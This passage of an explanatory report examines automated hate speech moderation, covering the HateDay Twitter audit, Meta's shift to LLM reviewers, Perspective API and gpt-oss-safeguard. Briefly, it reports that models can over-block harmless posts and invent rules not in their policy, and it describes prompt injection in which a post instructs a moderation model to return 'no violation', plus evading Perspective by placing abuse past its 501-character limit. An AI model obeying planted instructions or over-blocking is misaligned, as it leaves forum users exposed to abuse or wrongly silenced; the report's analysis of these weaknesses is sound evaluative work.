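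*HateDay*, the earlier study by Tonneau and colleagues, shows how much worse hate speech detectors perform on random tweets than on standard tests. Average precision was 87.2% on short sentences written to probe the detectors' known weaknesses, 40% on existing research datasets, and only 9.4% on random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because hate speech is rarer in random tweets, but platforms have to work at that lower rate, so 9.4% is the relevant figure. Even the best model for each language or country had no threshold at which precision and recall both exceeded 50%.

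The audit also included OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.1. The researchers gave it a definition of hate speech and asked it to answer 1 for hate or 0 for anything else. Because it gave no score, there was no threshold to adjust, and its result in each language is one point instead of a curve. Its recall was high only in languages where its precision was very low, and there it would have removed many permitted tweets.

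The prompt may have contributed to this. It told GPT-5.1 to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, but the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. Some of the model's false positives could therefore be correct under the prompt's broader definition.

Across the languages in the audit, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If the hypothetical forum automatically removed the top 3.2% of its million daily posts, it would delete about 1,500 hateful posts and 30,500 permitted ones. Precision would be less than 5%, and about half of the hateful posts would remain online.

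### Where the models went wrong

Offensive tweets were the largest group of false positives. On average, they made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores, and in some languages they outnumbered the hateful ones. Insults and hate speech use many of the same words, and insults are far more common. In *HateDay*, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Even if a classifier mistakes only a small share of insults for hate speech, those mistakes can make up most of the tweets it flags.

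The neutral tweets with high scores show other weaknesses. One read, "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?" "Subhumans" is a hateful word, but the author was asking about someone else's use of it. Another called emigration a catastrophe, and a slightly different spelling would have made it an attack on immigrants. A third was a reply saying "illegal migrants, they say it themselves". Whether it was hateful depends on the tweet it answered.

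A better model could fix the first two errors, since the information it needs is in the text. For the third, the model needs to see the conversation. Platforms have that information, as well as the author's history and any reports from users, so their private systems may do better than the public models in the audit. (The next section covers Meta's claims about its own systems.)

In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues also looked at the hateful tweets that models missed, those outside the top 1% of scores. Attacks based on politics or gender were overrepresented among them in most of the samples, while attacks based on race or religion were underrepresented. Models did better where the groups covered by research datasets matched the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76 across the languages and countries). The amount of training data had no significant correlation with performance.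 These results may help explain why English did so poorly despite having the most data, although a correlation based on a dozen samples is weak evidence of a cause. Collecting more examples may therefore not help a platform much if they cover the wrong targets.

### The cost of human review

A model that is bad at deciding which posts are hateful can still be useful for triage. A reviewer reading the forum's posts at random would have to read about 330 to find a hateful one. Among the 3.2% of posts the model scores highest, about one in 21 would be hateful. At 100 posts an hour, 40 people could read all 32,000 of these posts once in a single eight-hour shift.

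Finding most of the remaining hate speech takes much more work. *HateDay* estimates that moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hateful ones. In English alone, 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day. Reviewing only 1% would find between 20% and 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a system that concentrates on the hate speech most people see. It multiplies each tweet's hatefulness score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, and moderators start with the highest results. The number of tweets they can review in a day is

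tweets reviewed = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

In the main simulation, each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators review each tweet independently. At that rate, a thousand moderators could review about 267,000 tweets a day, or roughly 0.5% of those in English. The simulation's measure of success is the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that involves tweets the moderators review.

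Preventing most exposure to hateful tweets would cost much less than finding every hateful tweet, because engagement is very unevenly distributed. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of the total engagement. For English, preventing 80% of exposure would cost about $66 million a year, or 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Reviewing 80% of all hateful English tweets would cost 8.2% of revenue.

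Twitter's actual workforce was too small for either goal. The researchers took the number of moderators per language from the company's report for August to October 2023 and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech, which was its share of manual decisions in 2024. On these assumptions, the moderators could have prevented 24.5% of exposure on average across the six languages with staffing figures. They could have reduced exposure substantially in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

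The costs depend on how carefully and how quickly people work:

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators, all eight languages | Cost, English | Cost, all eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 1.3% of revenue | 7.9% of revenue |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

All these figures are for preventing 80% of exposure. They assume a wage of $20 an hour for reviewers of English tweets, adjusted for the cost of living elsewhere, which gives $15.15 for German and $4.53 for Arabic. They leave out management, training, office space and software, so the actual cost would be higher. But they also assume three reviewers per tweet, which is more than many platforms use.

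Tonneau and colleagues argue that weak enforcement was therefore partly a choice, since Twitter could have paid for much more review for less than the largest fines British law allows. This argument is convincing for English, because the cost stays low under every assumption in the table. It is weaker for all eight languages together, because the main estimate is 7.9% of revenue, a large expense for any company. Arabic and Turkish account for much of that total, since the models rank tweets badly in those languages, which makes human review more expensive.

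The comparison between full automation and triage is also somewhat biased toward triage. The simulation assumes that moderators correctly identify every hateful tweet they review, and it does not count permitted tweets that they remove by mistake. Real moderators would miss some hateful tweets and remove some permitted ones, especially if they agreed with each other no more often than the paper's trained annotators did.

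But human error would probably not reverse the result. Suppose the forum's reviewers read the top 3.2% of posts, catch all 1,500 hateful ones and wrongly remove 2% of the permitted ones. They would delete 610 permitted posts a day, for a precision of 71%. Automatically removing every post in the same group would delete 30,500 permitted posts a day.

A more serious limitation is that the measure of exposure counts engagement in a tweet's first ten minutes, the same ten minutes the simulation uses to choose which tweets to review. Moderators cannot prevent engagement that has already happened, so the result depends on early engagement predicting how many people see a tweet later, and on moderators acting quickly.

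The system also gives no weight to abuse that only its target sees. More than half of the tweets in the language samples were replies. A hateful reply with no likes may do great harm to the person who receives it, even if it does little to the public, but this system would put it at the bottom of the queue. To protect individual users, a platform would need to rank posts differently, for example by prioritizing replies or posts that their targets had reported, and would probably have to pay for more review.

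### Whether newer models change the result

The audit covers only text from one day on one platform. Twitter's owner, staff and rules have changed since 2022, so the removal rates are weak evidence about X today. The results on full automation should remain valid for longer, because hate speech is likely to remain rare and insults common, but they depend on models that are no longer the best available.

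The test of GPT-5.1 is particularly limited. It used one prompt, with no examples and no surrounding conversation, and newer models now outperform GPT-5.1. A better prompt greatly improved GPT-5.5's results in the German study of insult and defamation, so a test with a single prompt is weak evidence of what even GPT-5.1 could do.

Recent research on other kinds of data does not settle the matter. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. More than half of them used LLMs or other transformer models (the type of neural network LLMs are built on), but only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate speech, and only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Vergani concludes that better models do not automatically produce reliable detection. But these percentages describe what researchers chose to study, not how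 often the models were wrong.

In Hu's comparison, described in the first section, the newer model gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% of benign items and missed 19% of harmful ones. At those rates, it would flag 2,430 hateful posts and 99,700 permitted ones on the forum each day, a precision of about 2.4%. Hu's benign items may be harder to judge than ordinary posts, so the model's actual precision could be much higher. But a 10% false positive rate is more than 300 times the rate needed for 90% precision on the forum.

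Even measuring such a low error rate would be difficult with the audit's labels. The first author reviewed only tweets that at least one annotator had called hateful, so any hateful tweets that all three overlooked stayed labeled as permitted. If these made up 0.1% of the sample, a model that classified every tweet correctly would appear to have a precision of about 74%. These labeling errors can't explain the audited models' very low scores, but they could hide the difference between a good model and an excellent one.

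A model needs to be much less accurate for triage than for automatic removal. If a new model could place 80% of the forum's hateful posts in the top 1% of scores, instead of the top 10%, reviewers would have to read 10,000 posts a day instead of 100,000. Only 24% of those posts would be hateful, so removing them all automatically would still be indefensible, but human review would cost 90% less. The audit did not test LLMs for triage, because it ranked tweets only with the older classifiers and used GPT-5.1 only for verdicts.

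## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

A platform's private systems may do better than the public models in the Twitter audit, and Meta now relies on its own at a very large scale. By June 2026, LLMs were handling about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people. Meta says the models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, but it does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check this for hate speech.

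### Fewer automatic removals from January 2025

Meta's first big change reduced the work done by its moderation software. On 7 January 2025, the company announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It dropped several restrictions on speech about immigration and gender and renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct". The revised policy allowed users, for example, to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

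Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its decisions on individual posts, that it had also changed how it enforces the policy. According to the Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta's systems used to detect and remove violating content automatically. They can still detect possible hateful conduct, but removal now depends on reports from users or "Trusted Partners", outside organisations that can escalate posts to the company. Meta may still remove hateful posts proactively in countries experiencing crises and can use its automated tools against trends it considers high-risk.

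Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. But a platform can achieve that without improving its software, by acting on fewer flags. Suppose the hypothetical forum from the first section acted on a random quarter of its classifier's 22,640 daily flags. Wrong removals would fall from 19,940 to 4,985 and correct removals from 2,700 to 675, both drops of 75%.

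It is less clear how much more hate speech stayed online. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) covers a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that threats to US lawmakers had risen sharply after the changes, along with racist and gendered abuse. A Meta spokesman replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Both could be true, because comments aimed at lawmakers are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also measures prevalence under its own rules, so posts it began to allow in January 2025 do not count.

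A system that relies on reports also has to act on them. In January and February 2026, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, used Instagram's ordinary reporting tool to report 150 accounts and 103 posts. Israel National News reported that Instagram removed 7% of them. The League chose the items, so they are not a random sample, and it decided for itself that they broke the rules. But even if half were permitted, Instagram removed at most about 14% of the real violations.

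### Two posts with monkey emojis

The Oversight Board's February 2026 decision on two posts from May 2025 shows how the report-based system can fail. One post was a Brazilian video that reused a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user had labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys becoming prominent in Brazilian football, and captioned the video with a monkey emoji. The other was a comment under an Irish video that condemned racism. The commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with people represented by monkey emojis.

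Meta's classifier classified the Brazilian post as acceptable. It could not confidently detect that the Irish comment was in English, so it took no action. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta did not prioritise either for human review. When some of these people appealed, human reviewers left both up. Meta removed them in July 2025, after the Board had selected the cases.

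Meta blamed the reviewers' mistakes on ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance and faulty tools. One tool fault had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. These failures of both human review and software strengthen the case for a capable language model, since one that reads Portuguese would at least have understood the words in the post.

LLMs played no part in either case. At that stage, Meta was using them mainly to give a second opinion on content that its other systems had flagged for removal. This suited Meta's aim of reducing false positives, because the models could prevent the wrongful removal of permitted posts, but they could not catch hateful posts that nobody had flagged.

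A simpler filter would not have solved the problem either. The Board looked at the 150 public posts with the monkey emoji that drew the most engagement on Facebook over a year, and the same number on Instagram. The emoji most often accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users used it to dehumanise them, some to condemn racism, and some, apparently Black themselves, to joke about themselves. Software has to distinguish these uses, and Meta argues that its newer models are good at judging this kind of context.

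### From second opinion to main reviewer

In its integrity report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that an LLM had outperformed both its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. Meta planned to move to such models "over the next few years" and to use less human review in areas that were easy to automate.

On 19 March 2026, Meta formally announced that it would introduce the new systems across its apps once they consistently performed better than its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators. Meta again said the transition would take several years.

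According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 25 June that LLMs had already taken over about half of all requests for human review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, attributes a similar figure to Meta itself, citing the news site Axios. The figure covers only work that people would otherwise have done, not the much larger number of posts that Meta's older classifiers had been checking automatically for years.

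Meta reportedly aimed to go above 90% by the end of 2026. Hutchinson's headline applies that figure to staff, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes it as a share of the review workload for specific content formats. It is not clear whether those formats include hateful posts. The deadline is still a few weeks away, and Meta does not appear to have published an update, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has met the goal.

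People familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that Meta's main motive was to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denies this and says it wants better moderation. Critics inside the company also said that the change was happening too quickly, that the models had blocked or hidden harmless content, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance, all of which Meta rejects. The critics' account is hard to weigh because they are anonymous and their examples are not public, but Meta could settle the dispute over its performance measures by publishing them.

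According to heise online, Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In Hu's tests, described in the first section, models given identical instructions had very different error rates. Test results for Gemini would therefore be weak evidence of how well Muse Spark moderates.

### Meta's case for the change

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered around 80 languages. The two figures are hard to compare because one counts people and the other counts languages. Still, the benefit could be large for speakers of languages with few moderators. When a crisis breaks out, Meta can run more copies of a model much faster than it can hire and train people who speak the right language. But a model that covers a language may still moderate it badly. The best model in the Twitter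 audit covered Arabic but ranked Arabic tweets badly.

Meta also says that the models can keep up with regional slang, code words and the changing meanings of emojis. This is plausible where the company writes its rules into a prompt, because it can edit a prompt quickly.

Two reviewers can reach opposite decisions about the same post, as the annotators in earlier sections often did. Meta argues that AI helps it apply human judgement more evenly across billions of posts. But a fault in a shared system can affect decisions everywhere the system is used. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period, an error too large for a single reviewer to have caused. Meta did not say what kind of system the bug affected.

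The argument about reviewers' welfare depends less on accuracy. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which can be disturbing to look at all day. Even if a model only matched human reviewers, using it would spare them from seeing this material. The argument is weaker where the model performs worse than people, because users would then face more wrongful removals or more abuse.

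### The safeguards

Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. The model must meet accuracy benchmarks and consistently beat the existing systems. Once the model is in use, Meta monitors its accuracy and adjusts the model if problems arise. People continue to write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make what Meta calls the most complex and high-impact decisions.

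Comparing models with experienced reviewers is sensible, and a harder test than comparing them with average reviewers. But Meta has not said what the accuracy benchmarks are or whether a model must meet them separately for each policy and language. Requiring a model to be "better than the existing system" is also a weak test where the existing system is poor. A model that missed 70% of hateful posts in a language would pass if the old system missed 80%.

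The models may repeat some of the human reviewers' mistakes. According to heise online, Meta trained them partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals. In the monkey emoji cases, reviewers got both appeals wrong, and a model trained on those decisions would learn to leave similar posts up. Meta could correct these two labels because the Board had intervened, but the Board reviews very few of the company's decisions. As models take over more of the work, reviewers will also produce fewer new decisions to train and test the models on.

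Meta's clearest promise of human involvement is that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. This safeguard applies only after Meta has disabled an account, and only if the user appeals. It may also work less well than Meta suggests. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. Separate sections below cover wrongful bans and the right to human review in European law.

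### What the published results cover

Meta's published gains come from other kinds of violation:

| Area | Reported improvement | Reported change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught | None published |
| Impersonation of celebrities | User reports of the most impersonated down by over 80% | None published |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as much violating content found as by review teams | Down by more than 60% |
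| Ads with scams and other serious violations | Views down by 7% | None published |
| Hateful conduct | None published | None published |

Only the sexual solicitation result covers both kinds of error. The system found more violations and made fewer mistakes, so Meta did not simply lower the threshold for flagging content. The login scam figure is weaker evidence because a system that flagged every message would also catch scams that reviewers had missed. User reports of impersonation could fall for several reasons, but an 80% drop is hard to explain unless the system was removing many fake accounts.

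Success with scams may not carry over to hate speech. In one of Meta's examples, the AI detected that a website had a sporting goods store's real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious address. Someone can check whether the store owns that address. When a user writes "subhumans", a reviewer has to judge whether the user is attacking a group or quoting someone who did, and there is no similar fact to check. Reviewers disagree about these posts far more often, so even a very good model would have a less reliable standard to learn from.

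The Financial Times also reported internal tests in which LLMs made 13% fewer errors on average than people and found 10% more violations. If that is right, replacing reviewers modestly improved moderation overall. But the average covers all kinds of content, so the models could still do worse than people on hate speech. Suppose reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, both overall and on hate speech, and the models get 8.7% wrong overall, or 13% fewer. If 5% of decisions concern hate speech, the models could get 20% of those wrong, twice the reviewers' rate, and still average 8.7% by getting 8.1% of the rest wrong.

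### The latest integrity reports

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) includes enforcement data for the first half of 2026, when the models were taking over much of the review work. Meta's precision figures for that period imply that about 8% of removals on Instagram were wrong, down from nearly 13% in the third quarter of 2025. Facebook's error rate barely changed.

That is an improvement if Meta measured both periods the same way, and it is at odds with the claim that the models caused a general surge in wrongful removals. Many hate speech removals could still be wrong, however. If a platform removed nine spam posts for every hateful one, and 95% of the spam removals but only 60% of the hate speech removals were correct, its overall precision would be 91.5%.

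Meta also reports prevalence, its estimate of the share of all content views that go to violating posts. In the first half of 2026, prevalence stayed roughly level in most areas. The two exceptions were violent and graphic content, which increased because of events in the news, and adult nudity on Facebook, which fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, a drop Meta credits to LLMs. Meta did not list hateful conduct as an exception in this report or the previous two, which suggests that LLMs did not greatly change its prevalence.

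Measured prevalence depends on who labels the samples and how. When Meta changed its reviewers' training and procedures in late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to the way reviewers labelled the samples. In March 2026, it said that AI would help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards. Enforcement and measurement could then miss the same violations. If hateful posts received 0.30% of views, and both the enforcement and measurement models overlooked coded posts that accounted for a third of those views, Meta would report a prevalence of 0.20% and have no sign that anything was missing.

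Meta publishes how many posts it acted on for hateful conduct, how many of those decisions users appealed, and how many posts it later restored. The highlights of the latest report do not mention any of these figures. The number of restored posts does not give an error rate, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly removes never appeal, some appeals fail when they should succeed, and Meta sometimes restores posts because circumstances have changed. The counts also combine decisions by LLMs, older classifiers and people, so a rise or fall could not show which had improved or worsened.

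### What an outside check would need

To measure precision for hate speech, independent researchers would need a random sample of the posts that Meta's models had removed as hateful conduct, along with the conversation around each post. Labelling the sample would take fairly little work. If precision were around 90%, 1,000 labelled posts would give an estimate accurate to within about two percentage points. Researchers would need Meta's help to get the sample, because they cannot see posts once Meta has removed them.

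Measuring recall takes much more work. Researchers would need a random sample of everything people posted, including posts that nobody reported. Estimating recall to within about five percentage points takes roughly 300 hateful posts. At the forum's base rate of 0.3%, researchers would have to label about 100,000 posts to find that many, and repeat this for each language they wanted to check. Meta already samples content to estimate prevalence, so it could reduce the work by sharing those samples.

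Researchers would also need to know which decisions an LLM had made, which model it was, what instructions it had been given, and what human reviewers decided about the same posts without seeing its answer. Without the human decisions, researchers could find that the models made many mistakes but not whether people would have made fewer. People who know the language and local politics should label the posts, and Meta would have to disclose enough of its internal guidance for them to apply the same rule.

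### The Oversight Board's response

The Board's four co-chairs responded within days of the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, and detection on a scale that human reviewers cannot match. They also thought the change could improve reviewers' wellbeing and moderation in languages where it has been poor.

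They worried that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, may be biased or invent things, and may not adapt quickly enough in a crisis. They also worried about LLMs "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights at the centre of the design. They asked for regular audits based on actual performance and urged Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so that the public could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. If Meta broke those results down by policy and language, they would supply part of the missing evidence on hate speech.

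On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a research project on the use of LLMs in content moderation. According to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the project will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board asked the public for comments on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, how well models handle images, video, audio and less common languages, how appeals should work, and how to audit the results.

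The Board is better placed than any outside researcher to find out how the system treats hate speech. But its access is confidential, and the planned report will offer guidance to all technology companies, so it may not include Meta's error rates. The Board also knows most about the cases that reach it, which are not a representative sample.

### CyberWell and coded antisemitism

One response came from CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online in English and Arabic. CyberWell (2026) argues that moderation often fails when the hateful meaning is not in the words themselves. Its main example is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", and the post celebrates the Holocaust without naming its victims. In *CyberWell Policy Recommendations*, Cohen Montemayor (2025) had already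 given the Board a list of such codes, including "tiny hat" and emojis of noses, pigs and rats.

Besides emojis, CyberWell is concerned about users who present hatred as a joke, add a disclaimer to it, or put it in a username or an audio track instead of a caption. It also says that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hateful content.

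The examples are good evidence that coded antisemitism appears on Instagram, but they do not show how often Meta's new models miss it. CyberWell selected the posts because they were hateful, and an LLM may never have reviewed them. The Auschwitz video might be fairly easy for a current model that can examine the image, the number and the emoji together. A juice box next to a remark about "them" running the banks would be harder, and a model that gave the emoji too much weight would start flagging parents' posts about packed lunches. To test a model fairly, Meta would have to include both hateful and harmless posts that use the emoji.

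Meta could add CyberWell's list to a model's instructions in an afternoon, but someone still has to notice each new code first. A CyberWell news release (2026) describes the organisation as a trusted partner of Meta, so it can tell the company directly about codes aimed at Jews. Groups without such an organisation have to rely more on ordinary user reports, and in the two monkey emoji cases, 74 such reports did not get either post removed.

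## Moderation models that a small forum can run

Meta can send the cases that are hardest for its models to human reviewers, but a hobby forum may have three volunteer moderators, with jobs and families, to cover posts made at all hours. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that many volunteer moderators burn out, and an estimate that their unpaid work on Reddit is worth at least $3.4 million a year. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act add legal duties. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that these duties assume someone can measure harmful content.

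A model that deletes posts and suspends users on its own would relieve the volunteers of most of this work and now costs very little, but Luo and colleagues warned about such full automation in 2023. A forum can use a service that scores posts for a fixed quality such as "toxicity", or download a model that applies a rule the forum writes.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API, a free service that scores comments, in 2017. A forum's software sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition covers much speech that is not hateful, such as swearing at a referee, and may not cover a politely worded attack on an ethnic group. Perspective also scores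 threats, insults and "identity attacks" separately.

By February 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* later reported almost two billion a day from more than 1,000 partners.

The scores are hard to interpret. In training, between three and ten people rated each comment, and a comment that six out of ten called toxic got a label of 0.6. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so they do not match the level of agreement, or the frequency of toxic comments, on any real forum. A copy of the developer documentation published by ModsysML interprets a score of 0.9 as meaning that nine out of ten people would find the comment toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, which the documentation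 did not mention. Someone who knew this could have avoided detection by putting abuse after that point.

Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". In the Twitter audit, Perspective beat the other classifiers but was still far too inaccurate for automatic removal. Many operators followed the advice. The plugin for Discourse, a popular forum program, could ask writers to confirm that they wanted to post a comment that scored above a threshold, and could flag high-scoring posts for moderators. But Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, made for comment sections, rejected any comment that scored above a threshold, set to 0.8 by default, so operators who installed it without changing the settings were automating moderation.

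Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which researchers rescored a large collection of text snippets with a later version. About 10,000 snippets changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A forum with a fixed threshold could suddenly have become much more lenient without anyone there changing a setting.

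Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run only until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February. Discourse's staff have been directing forum owners to Discourse's own AI plugin, which uses LLMs and can take account of each community's needs.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

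In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and the content to check, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI suggests that a video game forum could use it to find posts about cheating. TechInformed reports that the smaller version, with about 20 billion parameters, fits on a graphics card with 16GB of memory. A volunteer could therefore run it on a good gaming computer.

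The test results are in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025):

| Model | Accuracy on several policies at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
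| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before the extra training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates how well the models judge individual policies, because OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 44%. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used. The F1 scores are easier to interpret, but they do not separate false positives from false negatives, and ToxicChat consists of messages to a chatbot, which may look quite different from forum posts. For a small forum, the most useful result is that the 20b model does almost as well as one six times its size.

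OpenAI states two main limitations of the model: a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and it may be too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. Speed and expense hardly matter to a forum with 2,000 posts a day. The first limitation matters more, because a forum that small will probably never have enough labels to train such a classifier.

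OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. OpenAI's multilingual test used general exam questions and did not measure classification, so a Swahili-language forum would have to do its own testing.

OpenAI also tested whether a user's message could trick the model into saying "access granted" against its instructions. The 20b model resisted only 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI considers this result less important because it does not recommend letting users talk to the model directly. But it may be more worrying for forums, because strangers write the posts their models read, and a post could include an instruction to return "no violation". The test used a chat setting, so the failure rate in moderation could be quite different.

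### How accurate such models are on real posts

In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models and four commercial ones on 3,306 English posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The open models, including gpt-oss-20b, were each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The researchers gave the models Bluesky's one-sentence definitions of rude, intolerant and threatening posts, then compared the answers with decisions by Bluesky's moderators and, for part of the sample, with their own labels.

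The open models did about as well as the commercial ones. They caught 81% to 97% of violations and passed 91% to 100% of permitted posts. For intolerance, which Bluesky defines as discrimination against protected groups, every model passed at least 98% of permitted posts. Most models, though not GPT-5 or gpt-oss-20b, missed substantially more violations for intolerance than for rudeness.

These figures cover only posts on which all the human moderators agreed, so they leave out the hardest cases. The sample of ordinary posts was also small, at 786, so even a model that made no mistakes on them could have an actual false positive rate of almost 0.4%. On a forum with 2,000 posts a day, of which 0.3% are hateful, that rate would produce about eight wrong flags a day, alongside at most six correct ones. A rate of 2% would produce about 40 wrong flags a day.

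A forum this size has a strong reason to use triage. A volunteer who reviews 100 posts an hour could check 46 flags in less than half an hour. If a script suspended the flagged users instead, the forum would wrongly suspend someone between 240 and 1,200 times a month.

In the same study, gpt-oss-20b reached the length limit while still reasoning on 60 posts and gave no answer. The researchers excluded these posts, but a forum's script would need a way to handle them. With the commercial models, Microsoft's content filter blocked between 130 and 324 posts per test. The researchers counted these as violations, but a forum that did the same would be enforcing Microsoft's rules as well as its own.

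### From a rule to a suspension

Suppose a neighbourhood forum writes this rule: "Hateful posts are not allowed. Do not use slurs or attack people for who they are. We delete posts that break this rule and suspend their authors." A volunteer gives the rule to a model along with each new post. If the model labels a post a "violation", a script deletes the post, suspends the author for a week and sends them the model's reasons.

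Setting up an AI moderator takes little skill. *VIRENA* (2026) describes a platform for simulating social media in research, where researchers create an AI moderator by filling in a form. They write a prompt, choose whether the moderator flags posts, deletes them or shows a warning, and set the number of violations that leads to a ban.

A forum member writes, "Landlords are parasites." The rule leaves unclear whether being a landlord is part of who someone is, so the outcome depends on how the model interprets it. If the forum lists the characteristics it means to protect, such as race, religion and disability, the post is clearly allowed.

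Another member writes that a man on the bus called her a slur, repeats the word, and asks whether anyone else has had trouble on that route. The rule bans slurs without exception, so a model that applies it literally will flag her post, and the script will suspend her. The volunteers could add an exception for quoting a slur to report or discuss it, but they probably wouldn't think of this until the model had made its first mistake and she had complained.

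When a forum's volunteers switch to a newer model, it may reverse the verdict on particular posts, even if it is just as accurate as the old one. A post that the old model allowed could now lead to a suspension under the same rule. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases, and *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) notes the same problem in moderation. A downloaded model stays the same until the volunteers replace it, but a company can update a hosted model at any time. Before switching, the volunteers could run both models on a few hundred old posts and read the ones where the verdicts differ.

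A forum that moderates with a script can involve a volunteer in three obvious ways. The script could hide a post until a volunteer has looked at it, which protects readers overnight and can be undone in the morning. It could delete the post but leave suspensions to a volunteer. Or it could delete posts and suspend users automatically, with a volunteer handling appeals, which requires the least work but leaves anyone suspended by mistake locked out until the appeal is decided. The first option needs only a small change to the script and seems the best choice for a forum with even one active moderator.

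### What happens when moderators work with automation

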